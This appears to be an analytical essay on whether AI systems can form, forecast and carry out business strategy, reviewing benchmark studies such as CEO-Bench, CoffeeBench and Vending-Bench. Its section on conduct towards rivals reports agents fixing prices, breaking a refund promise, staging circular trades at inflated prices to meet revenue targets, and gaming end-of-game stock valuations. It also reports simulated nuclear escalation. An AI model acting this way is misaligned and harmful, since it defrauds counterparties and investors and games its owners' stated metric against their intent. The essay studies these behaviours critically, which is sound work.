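Felin and Holweg make a good case that some valuable strategies contradict the data available at the time, but most bad ones do too. People remember the aircraft because it flew, though inventors of perpetual-motion machines also held beliefs that the data didn't support. Strategists need a way to tell promising contrarian beliefs from hopeless ones, and Felin and Holweg propose causal reasoning followed by experiment.

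It is less clear whether language models can do this. Their training text contains many causal theories as well as facts, and existing knowledge can suggest new actions through analogy. For example, unsold bread at closing time resembles an empty airline seat, so a grocer might borrow the airlines' practice of changing prices as time runs out. A grocer who copied the airlines carelessly would raise the price of bread in the evening, because airlines often charge more for late bookings. Airlines can do this because many late travellers must fly, but evening shoppers can do without the bread. An analogy is useful only if the causes match, so a model that matches only the wording will give bad advice.

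Felin and Holweg were also describing models trained mainly to predict text. Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more, which rewards a model for answers that prove correct, and agents can now run experiments through software tools. These changes weaken the claim that AI can only imitate past text. They are weaker evidence that AI can do strategy, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer quickly, and feedback on strategic decisions is slow and scarce.

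*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) accepts that machine and human reasoning differ, but argues on philosophical grounds that critics who merely point to the difference may underestimate what the models can do. This is a fair objection to any argument that uses only how a system works to conclude what it can't achieve, but it provides no evidence that a model can find a good strategy.

More direct evidence comes from *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026). On several theory-building tasks, individual models matched the average scientist in the sample, and some did better. The models' theories contained more causal paths and hidden variables than the scientists' theories. The models also compared well with scientists at dropping a theory when new evidence contradicted it. But the scientists' theories predicted more accurately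 for their complexity. On one hard task about gender inequality, the models and the average scientist did little better than chance. Topic experts and senior scientists did well on it, though the evidence that they outperformed the models was only suggestive.

These results are evidence that language models can build some causal theories, though the best people may still have an advantage on the hardest problems. The comparison with the best people matters more to a board than the comparison with the average person, because a board can hire experts for a decision of this size. Simpler theories also help a board because they have fewer assumptions to check.

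Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, divide strategic reasoning into four levels, each with its own question. Applied to the retail chain, the questions might be:

1. What will happen to sales if present trends continue?
2. What will happen if the chain opens ten more shops of the usual kind?
3. What would happen if it let other firms sell through its shops and website?
4. What new way of doing business would make it profitable to serve villages that no grocer serves now?

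They consider AI particularly strong at the first level and assign it the search for analogies at the third. Felin and Holweg's argument applies most strongly at the fourth, where the strategist has to build a new causal model instead of applying or extending an existing one. *Can AI Do Strategy?* leaves open the empirical question of whether AI must learn to reason causally before it can perform strategy, or could succeed by other means. Todd Zenger, one of the paper's four authors, helped develop the theory-based view of strategy that Felin and Holweg defend.

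### A test that could decide between them

Expert ratings can't settle this dispute, because experts judge strategies by past cases and may rate a truly new one poorly. A fair test would give managers and models the same company records, all dated after the models were trained, without telling either group what the problem is. Each would propose actions, explain why they should work and predict the results. A panel of experts would then estimate each proposal's chance of success without knowing who wrote it. Companies would try a random selection of the proposals that the panel expected to fail.

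If Felin and Holweg are right, the models will make few unpopular proposals, and most of those will fail, as the panel expects, while the managers' unpopular proposals will succeed more often than the panel expects. If the models' unpopular proposals do as well as the managers', and both beat the panel's estimates, it will be hard to maintain that AI can't depart usefully from past data.

If 20% of the managers' unpopular proposals succeeded and 10% of the models' did, the test would need about 100 of each for the gap to reach two standard errors. No retail chain could try 200 foreign markets, but an accelerator with hundreds of applicants or a retailer that tests new products could run that many trials. The results would be weaker evidence about decisions that a company can't try on a small scale first.

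## Forecasting the result of a choice

Once the retail chain has a list of options, the board needs to know how each is likely to turn out. Strategic foresight is the ability to predict uncertain, high-stakes outcomes correctly. An adviser with good foresight would be useful even if it never had an original idea, because it could tell the board which of other people's ideas would work.

Tests on past events can easily overstate a language model's foresight because the model may have read the outcome during training. If a researcher shows a model the 2022 accounts of 50 retailers and asks which of them failed in 2024, the model may remember the news reports. Hiding the names helps only if no other detail identifies a company, and a model with web search may find articles from after the event. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites work that treats this as a "non-identification problem"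 in economic forecasting, meaning that a correct answer doesn't show whether the model reasoned or remembered. A prospective test avoids the problem by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

### Thirty Kickstarter projects

Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde ran a prospective test for *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* using Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money to people who want to make a new product. They chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money and had launched after the training data of every model in the test ended. GPT-5 condensed each project's page into about 500 words, leaving out the project's name and the amount raised so far.

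Each of 19 models then judged which of two projects would raise more. The 30 projects form 435 pairs, and each model saw every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The researchers also gave 346 managers three of these comparisons each and combined their choices into one ranking. Three investors ranked all 30 projects, on paper and on camera so that they couldn't use AI. They were students or recent graduates of a highly ranked MBA programme, with experience in fields such as venture capital and consulting. Everyone finished between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers put the forecasts in a public archive before the results came in.

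The table gives the results. A rank correlation of 1 means the forecast put the projects in exactly the order of the money they raised, and 0 means no relation between the two orders.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Number out of 435 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | 344 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% | 339 |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 291 |
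| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 244 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | 226 |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 218 |

The paper's introduction puts the best investor at roughly 60%, or 261 pairs, but the 67% in its results section fits better with a correlation of 0.45.

Gemini's lead over the best investor could still be luck (p = 0.063). The 435 pairs all come from 30 results, so they provide less evidence than 435 independent pairs would. Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and the top score in a large group is usually due partly to chance. But the models averaged 0.51, so even a typical one did slightly better than the best investor. In a second sample of 26 projects, which only models judged, Gemini's score fell to 0.63, and GPT-5 reached 0.69 in a high-effort setting.

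A very simple rule would have done about as well as the best investor, so the human opponents seem to have been fairly weak. Of the 30 projects, 13 were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software. The rule is to pick the physical product, and to toss a coin when both projects are of the same kind. It gets 192 of the 221 mixed pairs right and, on average, half of the other 214, for a total of 299 pairs, or 69%. The rule was chosen after the results were known, but it also gets 67% of the pairs right in the second sample. Gemini got 344 pairs right, well above the rule's total, so its judgments must have drawn on more than the difference between physical products and software.

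Investors usually care more about finding the few big winners than about the order of the rest. The five most successful projects raised $1.17 million, 78% of which went to a modular vacuum cleaner and a ring for controlling a computer. The managers, whose ranking was poor overall, ranked both products in their top five, as did 11 of the models. Each of the three investors missed at least one. Two products are too few to show who can spot a winner, but they show that a forecaster can rank most projects badly and still choose good investments.

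Combining forecasts didn't help much. The best investor and Gemini together scored 0.67, worse than Gemini alone. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini together scored 0.77, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde warn that a human who has the final say over a better forecaster can make its forecasts worse. Their test supports this only for rankings that people and models made separately. In other experiments, executives worked with a model while making up their minds. A company also can't know beforehand which model will forecast best.

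The result applies most directly to a company that has to sort many similar proposals, such as new products or firms to buy, using short written descriptions. It applies less to the retail chain's move abroad. Kickstarter campaigns end within weeks, and a project can raise a lot of money and never make a profit. Giving everyone the same 500 words made the contest fair but excluded what an experienced investor might learn by meeting the founders. The forecasts also had no effect on how the campaigns turned out, while the success of shops in Portugal would depend on how well the chain ran them and how local rivals responded.

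### AI against skilled forecasters

Forecasting tournaments cover a much wider range of events. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Many of the best systems use a harness in which one or more language models search the news, gather data and estimate a probability. The benchmark's ranking is based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

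*AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed to match superforecasters on ForecastBench, though it called the benchmark relatively easy. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reached a similar conclusion about several systems in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics, AI matched the superforecasters in May, and 17 submissions ranked above them in a preliminary table by July. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. On these, a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast, but the margins of error overlap so much that the institute describes the result as parity rather than a lead.

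The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how well they would have done on later questions. It plans a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although they do best in teams that discuss and revise. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but a fair contest would let people work the way that suits them best.

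Good Judgment also suggests that AI systems may be copying the market. In an earlier ForecastBench analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Dominus (2026) calculated that by 11 August, after a correction for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market price. The superforecasters hadn't beaten it either, so this is no evidence that people are better. Some systems probably do more than copy, since a system that only copied prices couldn't make money by betting against the market. The start-up FutureSearch has gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio of such bets, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, though a few months of profit could be luck. But no market quotes odds on whether one grocery chain will make money in Portugal, so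 a system that depends on prices would lose its best source of information on that question.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has people and AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions in the same months, which avoids an outdated baseline. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In the tournament that ran from January to April, a team of bots came close. The table shows the bot team's average score against a team of ten professionals, whose forecasts the bots couldn't see. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

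| Type of question | Second quarter of 2025 | Early 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| A number | −23.2 | 3.47 |
| All questions | −20.03 | −1.25 |

The 95% confidence interval for the latest overall score runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so 99 questions are too few to determine which team is better. The samples for each question type are smaller still, with only nine multiple-choice questions. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots did somewhat better than the top bot alone, and that adding many weaker bots made the forecasts worse.

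On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it, according to Hindustan Times. The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best forecasters, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI start-up Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Still, the tournaments make it hard to argue that skilled people are clearly better than the best AI systems at forecasting public events a few months ahead.

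AI forecasts are also far cheaper and faster. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The chain's board could therefore ask about each of 20 countries and several ways of entering them. Companies have begun to buy such forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* mentions a large American company that receives scenarios for regulation in its sector from the start-up Mantic. The system still only informs the decision, which is the first degree of handover.

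### Forecasts of a year or more

The chain would need to know how its foreign shops will be doing in three or five years, and there is almost no evidence about AI forecasts that far ahead. Forecasts in the Metaculus Cup extend about four months ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

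There is a little more evidence on human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. No AI system took part, so the study can't show whether AI would lose more accuracy than people as forecasts reach further ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, believes human judgment is still better than AI's over periods of years, but he has no rigorous test to support this.

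AI systems readily give long-term forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's system took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. It gave sensible reasons, such as the number of viruses that cause colds, but nobody can score the forecast for years.

Developers can get feedback sooner by giving a system only old data and asking it about events that have since happened. They can repeat the test as often as they like with different instructions, which wouldn't work with people because they can't forget what they know. But for a language model, the test works only if nothing in its training reveals the outcome. A reliable test of ten-year forecasts would therefore need a model whose training text stopped more than ten years ago.

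Long forecasts may also underestimate departures from past patterns, and strategic decisions are often bets on such departures. Skilled forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, then adjust a little for the case at hand. Metaculus instructs its bots to put extra weight on the status quo. This is good advice for the next four months, but over a longer period the world has more time to change. For example, leading forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress year after year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

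### What will happen if the board acts

Most of these tests measure how well a system predicts what will happen, but a board needs to know what will happen if it acts and how that differs from what would happen if it didn't.

Suppose the retail chain wants to know whether opening shops in Portugal would raise its total profit within three years. Consumer spending across Europe is equally likely to be strong or weak, and affects the chain's shops both at home and abroad. The board sees early spending figures and usually expands when they look good.

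| | Strong spending | Weak spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the board enters Portugal | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of higher profit if it enters | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of higher profit if it stays at home | 60% | 30% |

An outside forecaster knows everything in this table but hasn't seen the spending figures. If the chain enters Portugal, there is an 80% chance that spending is strong, so the forecaster correctly puts the chance of higher profit at 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. If the chain stays at home, there is only a 20% chance that spending is strong, so the chance of higher profit is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%. Entering Portugal adds ten percentage points when spending is strong and takes away ten when spending is weak, but a director who compares the two forecasts will conclude that it adds 24. If the board ignored the spending figures, the chance of higher profit would be 45%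 whether the chain entered Portugal or stayed at home.

The 60% and 36% figures are conditional forecasts, which give the chance of an outcome in cases where the board makes a certain choice. The director wanted a causal forecast, an estimate of how much the choice itself changes that chance. In a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute's experts expect gradual improvement but still think AI is behind top superforecasters on such questions.

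A forecaster can get closer to a causal forecast by asking about each situation separately, as the table does for strong and weak spending. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to work through but not for a model. At least one company already tries something like this, though no study has shown how well it works. Choosing which factors to include still requires the kind of causal theory that Felin and Holweg think AI lacks.

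Such forecasts are hard to check because the board can take only one course. If an adviser makes conditional forecasts for four options, the board can score only the forecast for the option it chooses. That forecast is more likely to be too high than too low, because the board tends to choose the option with the best forecast, and an overestimate helps an option come first. A causal forecast is even harder to score because it also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which the board never finds out.

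The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to compare different kinds of forecast. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, as many times as they need. The real world is harder to predict than a game, but the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal forecasts may be similar in both. Researchers can also compare forecasts with results in simulated companies, as with the cash forecasts that agents make in the Princeton team's CEO-Bench.

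## Steering a simulated company over months

An accurate forecast does little for a company if its managers don't act on it. Once the retail chain has opened in Portugal, someone has to set prices, notice when customers leave, decide which problem to fix first and make the money last until the shops cover their costs. Researchers use simulated companies to test how well agents do this, because they can rerun the same months with a different model.

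Most of the tests described so far used separate questions, so a poor answer to one didn't make the next one harder. In a simulated company, each decision affects later ones. Money spent on advertising is no longer available for repairs, and the customers it brings in may overload the service. The agent can see that people are cancelling but has to work out why. It pays costs at once and sees the benefits weeks later, while rivals improve their own products.

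The drawback of these tests is that an agent can make only the moves the simulator's designers allow. The tests therefore measure how well it steers a business whose basic form the designers have already chosen.

### Five hundred days at a software company

Princeton's *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts agents in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. A separate benchmark on capital allocation has the same name. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent runs it for 500 simulated days, and its score is the cash left at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

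The agent has 34 tools, which it uses by writing programs. It can set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add server capacity and negotiate with large customers. It can also search a 19-table database covering subscriptions, support requests and payments. Customers fall into 26 groups, some of which the agent discovers only by paying for market research.

Each day's cash equals the previous day's cash, plus subscription payments and income from ads in the product, minus the day's costs. The costs are server capacity, the computing that customers use, support, product development, advertising, a fee for each sales lead, and research. Customers pay only on their billing days, and a research project can take weeks to improve the product.

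Every customer has a hidden minimum quality for each price. People subscribe if the product seems to meet that minimum, and cancel on a billing day once no plan seems to meet it. An agent that cuts support will have more cash the next day, but over the following weeks, unsolved problems make the product seem worse, people cancel, and the company's reputation falls. Because of the poor reputation, each advertising dollar then brings in fewer new customers.

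Competitors make the task harder by raising customers' expectations. In the standard setting, a rival can copy 20% to 50% of the quality the agent adds through general development. If the agent improves the product by ten points, customers may soon expect two to five points more from every company. Rivals find it harder to copy improvements made for one group of customers. The task became much easier when Chen and colleagues removed the competitors.

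At the start of each simulated week, the harness deletes the record of what the agent has done. The agent keeps its instructions, the company database and a file of its own notes. Chen and colleagues did this because two existing harnesses did not manage memory reliably over 500 days.

A model's performance depends heavily on its harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code, the company's product for programmers, than in the researchers' simple harness, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Both took fewer turns per simulated day. Chen and colleagues suspect that the products' built-in instructions, written for software engineering, are the cause. A company that tested a model in one product and then used it in another could therefore find that it manages very differently.

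### A fixed plan that beat the models

The paper's first version and its revision differ on whether the best models can beat a baseline that follows a fixed set of simple rules and uses no language model. The table shows the final cash in each model's best run.

| | First version | Revised version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not tested | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | $11.3 million |
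| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.4 million |
| Rule-based baseline | $15.8 million | $15.8 million |

In the first version, GPT-5.5 also beat the baseline, with $21.3 million. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports another result for Fable 5, $47.15 million. One of Fable 5's three runs in that set ended because the model refused to continue, and Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in the other two. In the revised version, all the models finished below the baseline, and only the three in the table ended with more money than they started with.

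Opus 4.8's best result fell by more than 90% between versions of CEO-Bench, while the baseline's didn't change. The revision may have closed a loophole in the simulator's rules that the model had used, or the model may have been lucky the first time. Anyone who cites the benchmark as evidence that AI can or can't run a company should say which version they mean.

In the first version, ten models had three runs each, and about two thirds of the runs ended in bankruptcy. Five models failed every time, and Grok 4.20 never lasted more than 37 days. Claude Opus 4.7 always survived but lost money, ending its best run with $390,000. It responded to setbacks by cutting spending, which kept the company alive but left it unable to grow.

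A company in this simulation has to lose money before it can make any. In its best run in the revised version, Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 in cash by day 30, and its balance rose and fell sharply for much of the run. A board judging the agent after a month would have had difficulty telling it from one that was simply wasting money, and might have dismissed it.

Chen and colleagues also tried a 50-day variant, in which the agents knew they had less time. In the first version of the paper, only GPT-5.5 made a profit in this variant, so the models' difficulties aren't due only to planning over long periods or forgetting notes. Fifty days leaves little time to recover an investment, so an agent with no quick way to earn money should spend as little as possible. The agents that lost a lot had not adapted their plans to the deadline.

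Some agents also used their information poorly. Each customer group responds best to one of five advertising channels, and the agent can work out which one from past results. Most models in the first version put less than 20% of their advertising money into the best channel, which is worse than choosing at random. The stronger models chose better channels and forecast the company's cash four weeks ahead more accurately.

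The baseline uses very little information. It sets prices once and sells to a single group of customers. Each day it spends $6,000 on development for that group, $200 on general development and, from day 20, $750 on advertising. It adjusts server capacity to match recent use and increases support spending as customers arrive. It never does market research, negotiates or reads complaints. Without income, its development and advertising alone would use up the $1 million in about five months, so the plan is fairly bold.

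The comparison favors the baseline because Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it and kept the best, using the same random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's chance events) as in the agents' runs. If 24 versions of the rules and three runs of a model differed only by luck, the rules would produce the best result 24 times in 27, or 89% of the time. The true advantage is somewhat smaller because some versions gave identical results. The baseline also had the best advertising channel for its customers built in, while the agents had to find it.

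The reporting also favours the models because it uses the best of three runs. A company gets only one attempt, so the typical run would matter more to it. With only one seed, the test can't show how the models or the rules would do in a different market. No people played, so nobody knows what a competent manager would have earned. Chen and colleagues put the maximum possible earnings at about $2.2 billion, but this is a loose upper bound because it assumes that every customer group stays and pays the highest price it will accept.

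The baseline shows that a simple plan could have earned $15.8 million. The agents could have followed almost the same plan and could write programs to test their ideas, yet none did as well in the revised version. A fairer test would tune the baseline's rules on other seeds, require the baseline to find the best advertising channel itself, and compare its average results with the agents' on seeds new to both.

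### Newer models in the coffee trade

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) gives several newer models a similar test with a fairer baseline. It simulates a supply chain of two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers. The model under test runs one roaster for 90 days, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. Each firm starts with $7,000 in cash and can bargain with all the others.

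The baseline is a rule-based roaster that sets prices from its own costs and recent market prices, buys only what it can afford, and stocks up before a festival. Unlike the baseline in CEO-Bench, it uses only information that the agents can see. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Who runs the roaster | Net income | Gross margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | 52% |
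| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | 29% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | 28% |
| Rule-based baseline | $3,163 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | 8% |

The two leaders earned between four and five times as much as the baseline. Most of the other models were too close to the baseline to distinguish from it, because its results varied by thousands of dollars between runs. GPT-6 Astra wrote a trading program that issued more than half of the model's commands. Claude Sonnet 5.5 offered farmers 15% less than their asking price on average, while other models offered 2% to 9% less. It paid about $4 a kilogram for beans that cost the others $5 to $7.

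Sugiura and colleagues point out that Sonnet's lead came largely at the farmers' expense. This benefits the roaster, but if both roasters bargained the same way, the farmers might have less to invest in the next crop. That problem has little time to appear in a 90-day simulation.

These results are good evidence that the best models can now run a small trading business better than simple rules can, but they are weaker evidence about strategy. Most of the roaster's decisions are purchases and sales that recur within days, so an agent can correct its mistakes. The main exception is a single upgrade to the roasting equipment, which pays off only if the agent buys it early and can sell the extra coffee. CoffeeBench therefore mostly tests decisions that fall between operations and strategy.

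### Choosing between an old business and a new technology

In 2024, a University of Cambridge team compared GPT-4o with 344 people, including students and senior bank executives, at running a company in a simulated car market. Mudassir, Munir and colleagues described the experiment in *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, a *Harvard Business Review* article. GPT-4o beat the best human players on nearly every measure, including profit and market share, but the game's board of directors dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the top students. Like the executives, GPT-4o had tuned its company closely to normal conditions and coped badly with sudden shocks such as the collapse in demand during the pandemic.

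*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) made a broader comparison with Back Bay Battery, a game that business schools use to teach innovation. The player manages a battery company for eight simulated years. At the start, an established technology brings in about 80% of revenue, and a newer one, the supercapacitor, brings in 20%. Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a small research budget between the two technologies.

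Sales in the established business fall around the fourth year, when foreign competitors cut their prices. The supercapacitor could replace the lost sales, but it needs several years of steady research before many customers want it. A player who waits until the downturn to invest in it has probably waited too long, while moving too much money too early sacrifices the profits that pay for the research. The game also dismisses players after repeated losses or badly missed forecasts. The investments are hard to reverse because money spent on one technology doesn't help the other, and lost years can't be recovered.

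Allen and McDonald tested 34 models on the game Back Bay Battery and compared their results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students. They changed the names of the company, its technologies and its customers because the game might have been in the models' training data. When they asked six models how to win the game under its original name, four gave advice that matched public teaching materials. None of the six could give useful advice about the game under its new name.

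Models improved until early 2025, when OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash all beat the students' average. Larger models from later in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below both the students and those earlier models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made good profits from the old technology but invested too little in the new one. GPT-5 gave the long wait for results as a reason to stop supercapacitor research, although it is also a reason to start early.

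GPT-5 favoured the short term when it controlled a budget, although models including GPT-5 usually favoured the long term in their recommendations in the "trendslop" study by Romasanta and colleagues. The two tests differ in many ways, but a board shouldn't assume that an agent will invest in line with the advice it gives.

The low scores also depend on what counts as success. Allen and McDonald's score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue, and final-year revenue from the new technology, after scaling each from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best. A player with the highest profit and the lowest result on the other two measures would score 0.33, below a player with 0.6 on all three, who would score 0.6. If profit counted for 80% and the other two for 10% each, the first player would score 0.8 and rank higher. The standard instructions didn't tell the models which result mattered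 most.

Allen and McDonald therefore tried instructions that emphasised the new technology. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly better, so misunderstanding the goal explains at most part of their weakness. The earlier models had balanced the old business and the new technology well without being told what to aim for, but they lost that balance under the new instructions. o3-mini did much worse than before, putting so much money into the new technology that the old business failed and the game dismissed the model.

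The students are an imperfect comparison. They were taking a course on this kind of problem, which probably led them to expect the new technology to matter. They also played outside class, without supervision. The study is still the best available comparison with people on a long-term investment, but all its named models date from 2025 or earlier, so it can't show whether the decline continued.

### Conduct towards rivals

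Companies also make money by bargaining with others and sometimes by deceiving them. A simulation that scores only profit will reward an agent for either, so researchers have begun to record how agents treat suppliers, customers and competitors.

In Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The difficulties include dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The score is the average final balance over five runs. Chen and colleagues report that Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could reach about $63,000.

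In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents sell to the same customers and can write to one another. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 and broke 11 agreements. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, persuaded its rivals to fix prices and promised a customer a refund that it never sent. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. They included no explicit limit, though a person might assume that they excluded fraud.

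CoffeeBench tests how the objective affects conduct in a more controlled way. In the ordinary 90-day runs, no tested agent traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message. Sugiura and colleagues then ran 30-day games in which both roasters had to reach $20,000 in revenue or lose their position. The instructions included the line "revenue is the only metric used for evaluation and survival decisions". No model had earned $20,000 in 30 days without a target.

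GPT-6 Astra soon proposed a way to meet the target without finding any customers. Each roaster would sell the other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram. Each would record $30,000 in revenue for coffee worth about $500 at the market price, and the $30,000 they owed each other would cancel out. Auditors call this a circular trade, and companies have used such trades to deceive investors.

The scheme works only if the other company agrees to it. The table shows how many runs out of three included a circular trade at an inflated price when GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster and another model ran its rival. In the last two columns, the target was $8,000 in net income instead of revenue.

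| Model running the rival | Revenue target | Income target, no final stock valuation | Income target, final stock valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same revenue target but refused, objecting that the trade had no economic substance. Three runs are too few to show that it would always refuse, since an agent that accepted such offers half the time would still refuse three in a row one time in eight. But the differences between partners suggest that a company can't judge the risk by testing its own agent alone. If many competitors used the same model, an agent inclined to collude would find willing partners more often.

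Changing the target from revenue to profit didn't solve the problem. Two copies of GPT-6 Astra sold each other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000, about 1,700 times what it had cost. Each recorded the sale as profit and kept the purchase on its books as stock worth $12,000. One of them then turned away real orders from retailers because roasting coffee would have used up the expensive kilogram.

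Such trades became unprofitable and rare when Sugiura and colleagues valued leftover stock at recent market prices at the end of the game, but the two copies of Astra found another method. They stopped selling their better coffee to shops before the end and sold it to each other at the highest price the valuation allowed. In a separate test, adding one sentence that either forbade fraud or warned of an audit eliminated the trades at inflated prices. The agents then tried to meet the target by legitimate means, such as selling coffee for less than it cost.

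A stated deadline can also change how an agent treats an opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender. GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated sharply when it knew a deadline was near. Nobody could die in these simulations, so the results are poor evidence of what a model would do in a real war, but they do suggest that an agent's caution in one test may disappear when a deadline changes.

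### Stating an objective to a system that decides alone

Owners rarely write down everything they want. A manager told to raise revenue usually understands that the company must also obey the law, keep its customers and stay in business, though some managers ignore this. The simulations suggest that some agents will pursue the stated measure at the expense of everything the instructions leave out, and that others, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, will at least refuse an obvious fraud.

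A poorly chosen measure can do harm even when the agent is honest. If the retail chain orders an agent to reach €20 million in Portuguese sales within a year, the agent could charge €8 for goods that cost the chain €10. It would reach the target after selling 2.5 million items, and the chain would lose €5 million. A ban on fraud wouldn't prevent this, just as it didn't stop the coffee roasters from selling below cost.

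A fixed end date creates a different problem because it penalizes investments that take longer to pay off. Suppose that on day 470 of CEO-Bench, an agent can spend $100,000 on an improvement that would bring in $10,000 every 30 days. The improvement would pay for itself in ten months, but it would lower the agent's final score by $90,000, so an agent trying to maximize its score should turn it down. In the first version of the paper, Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers partway through its best run, cut its spending, and still finished with more cash than any other model. This gave it the highest score, even though few investors would want to buy a software company with no customers.

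A person who has to approve each decision can catch some of these mistakes. A director who saw a contract for coffee at $1,000 a kilogram would probably question it. When the system decides alone, somebody has to foresee the problem and forbid it, or find it afterwards. Simple limits work fairly well in operations. For example, the chain can require approval before its software pays twice the usual price for milk, and this will rarely block a good order.

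Such limits are less useful for strategy because good strategic decisions are often unusual too. A limit strict enough to stop every strange deal would also send most real changes of direction to the board, so the system would no longer be deciding alone. For the system to decide alone safely, the board would have to state in advance how much profit it would give up for growth, how much risk it would accept and how far ahead the system should plan. Directors often disagree about these questions and may settle them only when they face a particular decision.

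## Real businesses run by AI systems

Since 2025, Andon Labs, the San Francisco start-up that created Vending-Bench, has put agents in charge of several real shops. Customers haggle and lie, staff arrive late, and the rent is due whether or not anything sells. There are too few shops to show how often agents fail, but they reveal problems that designers of simulations did not anticipate.

### A shop in the office lunchroom

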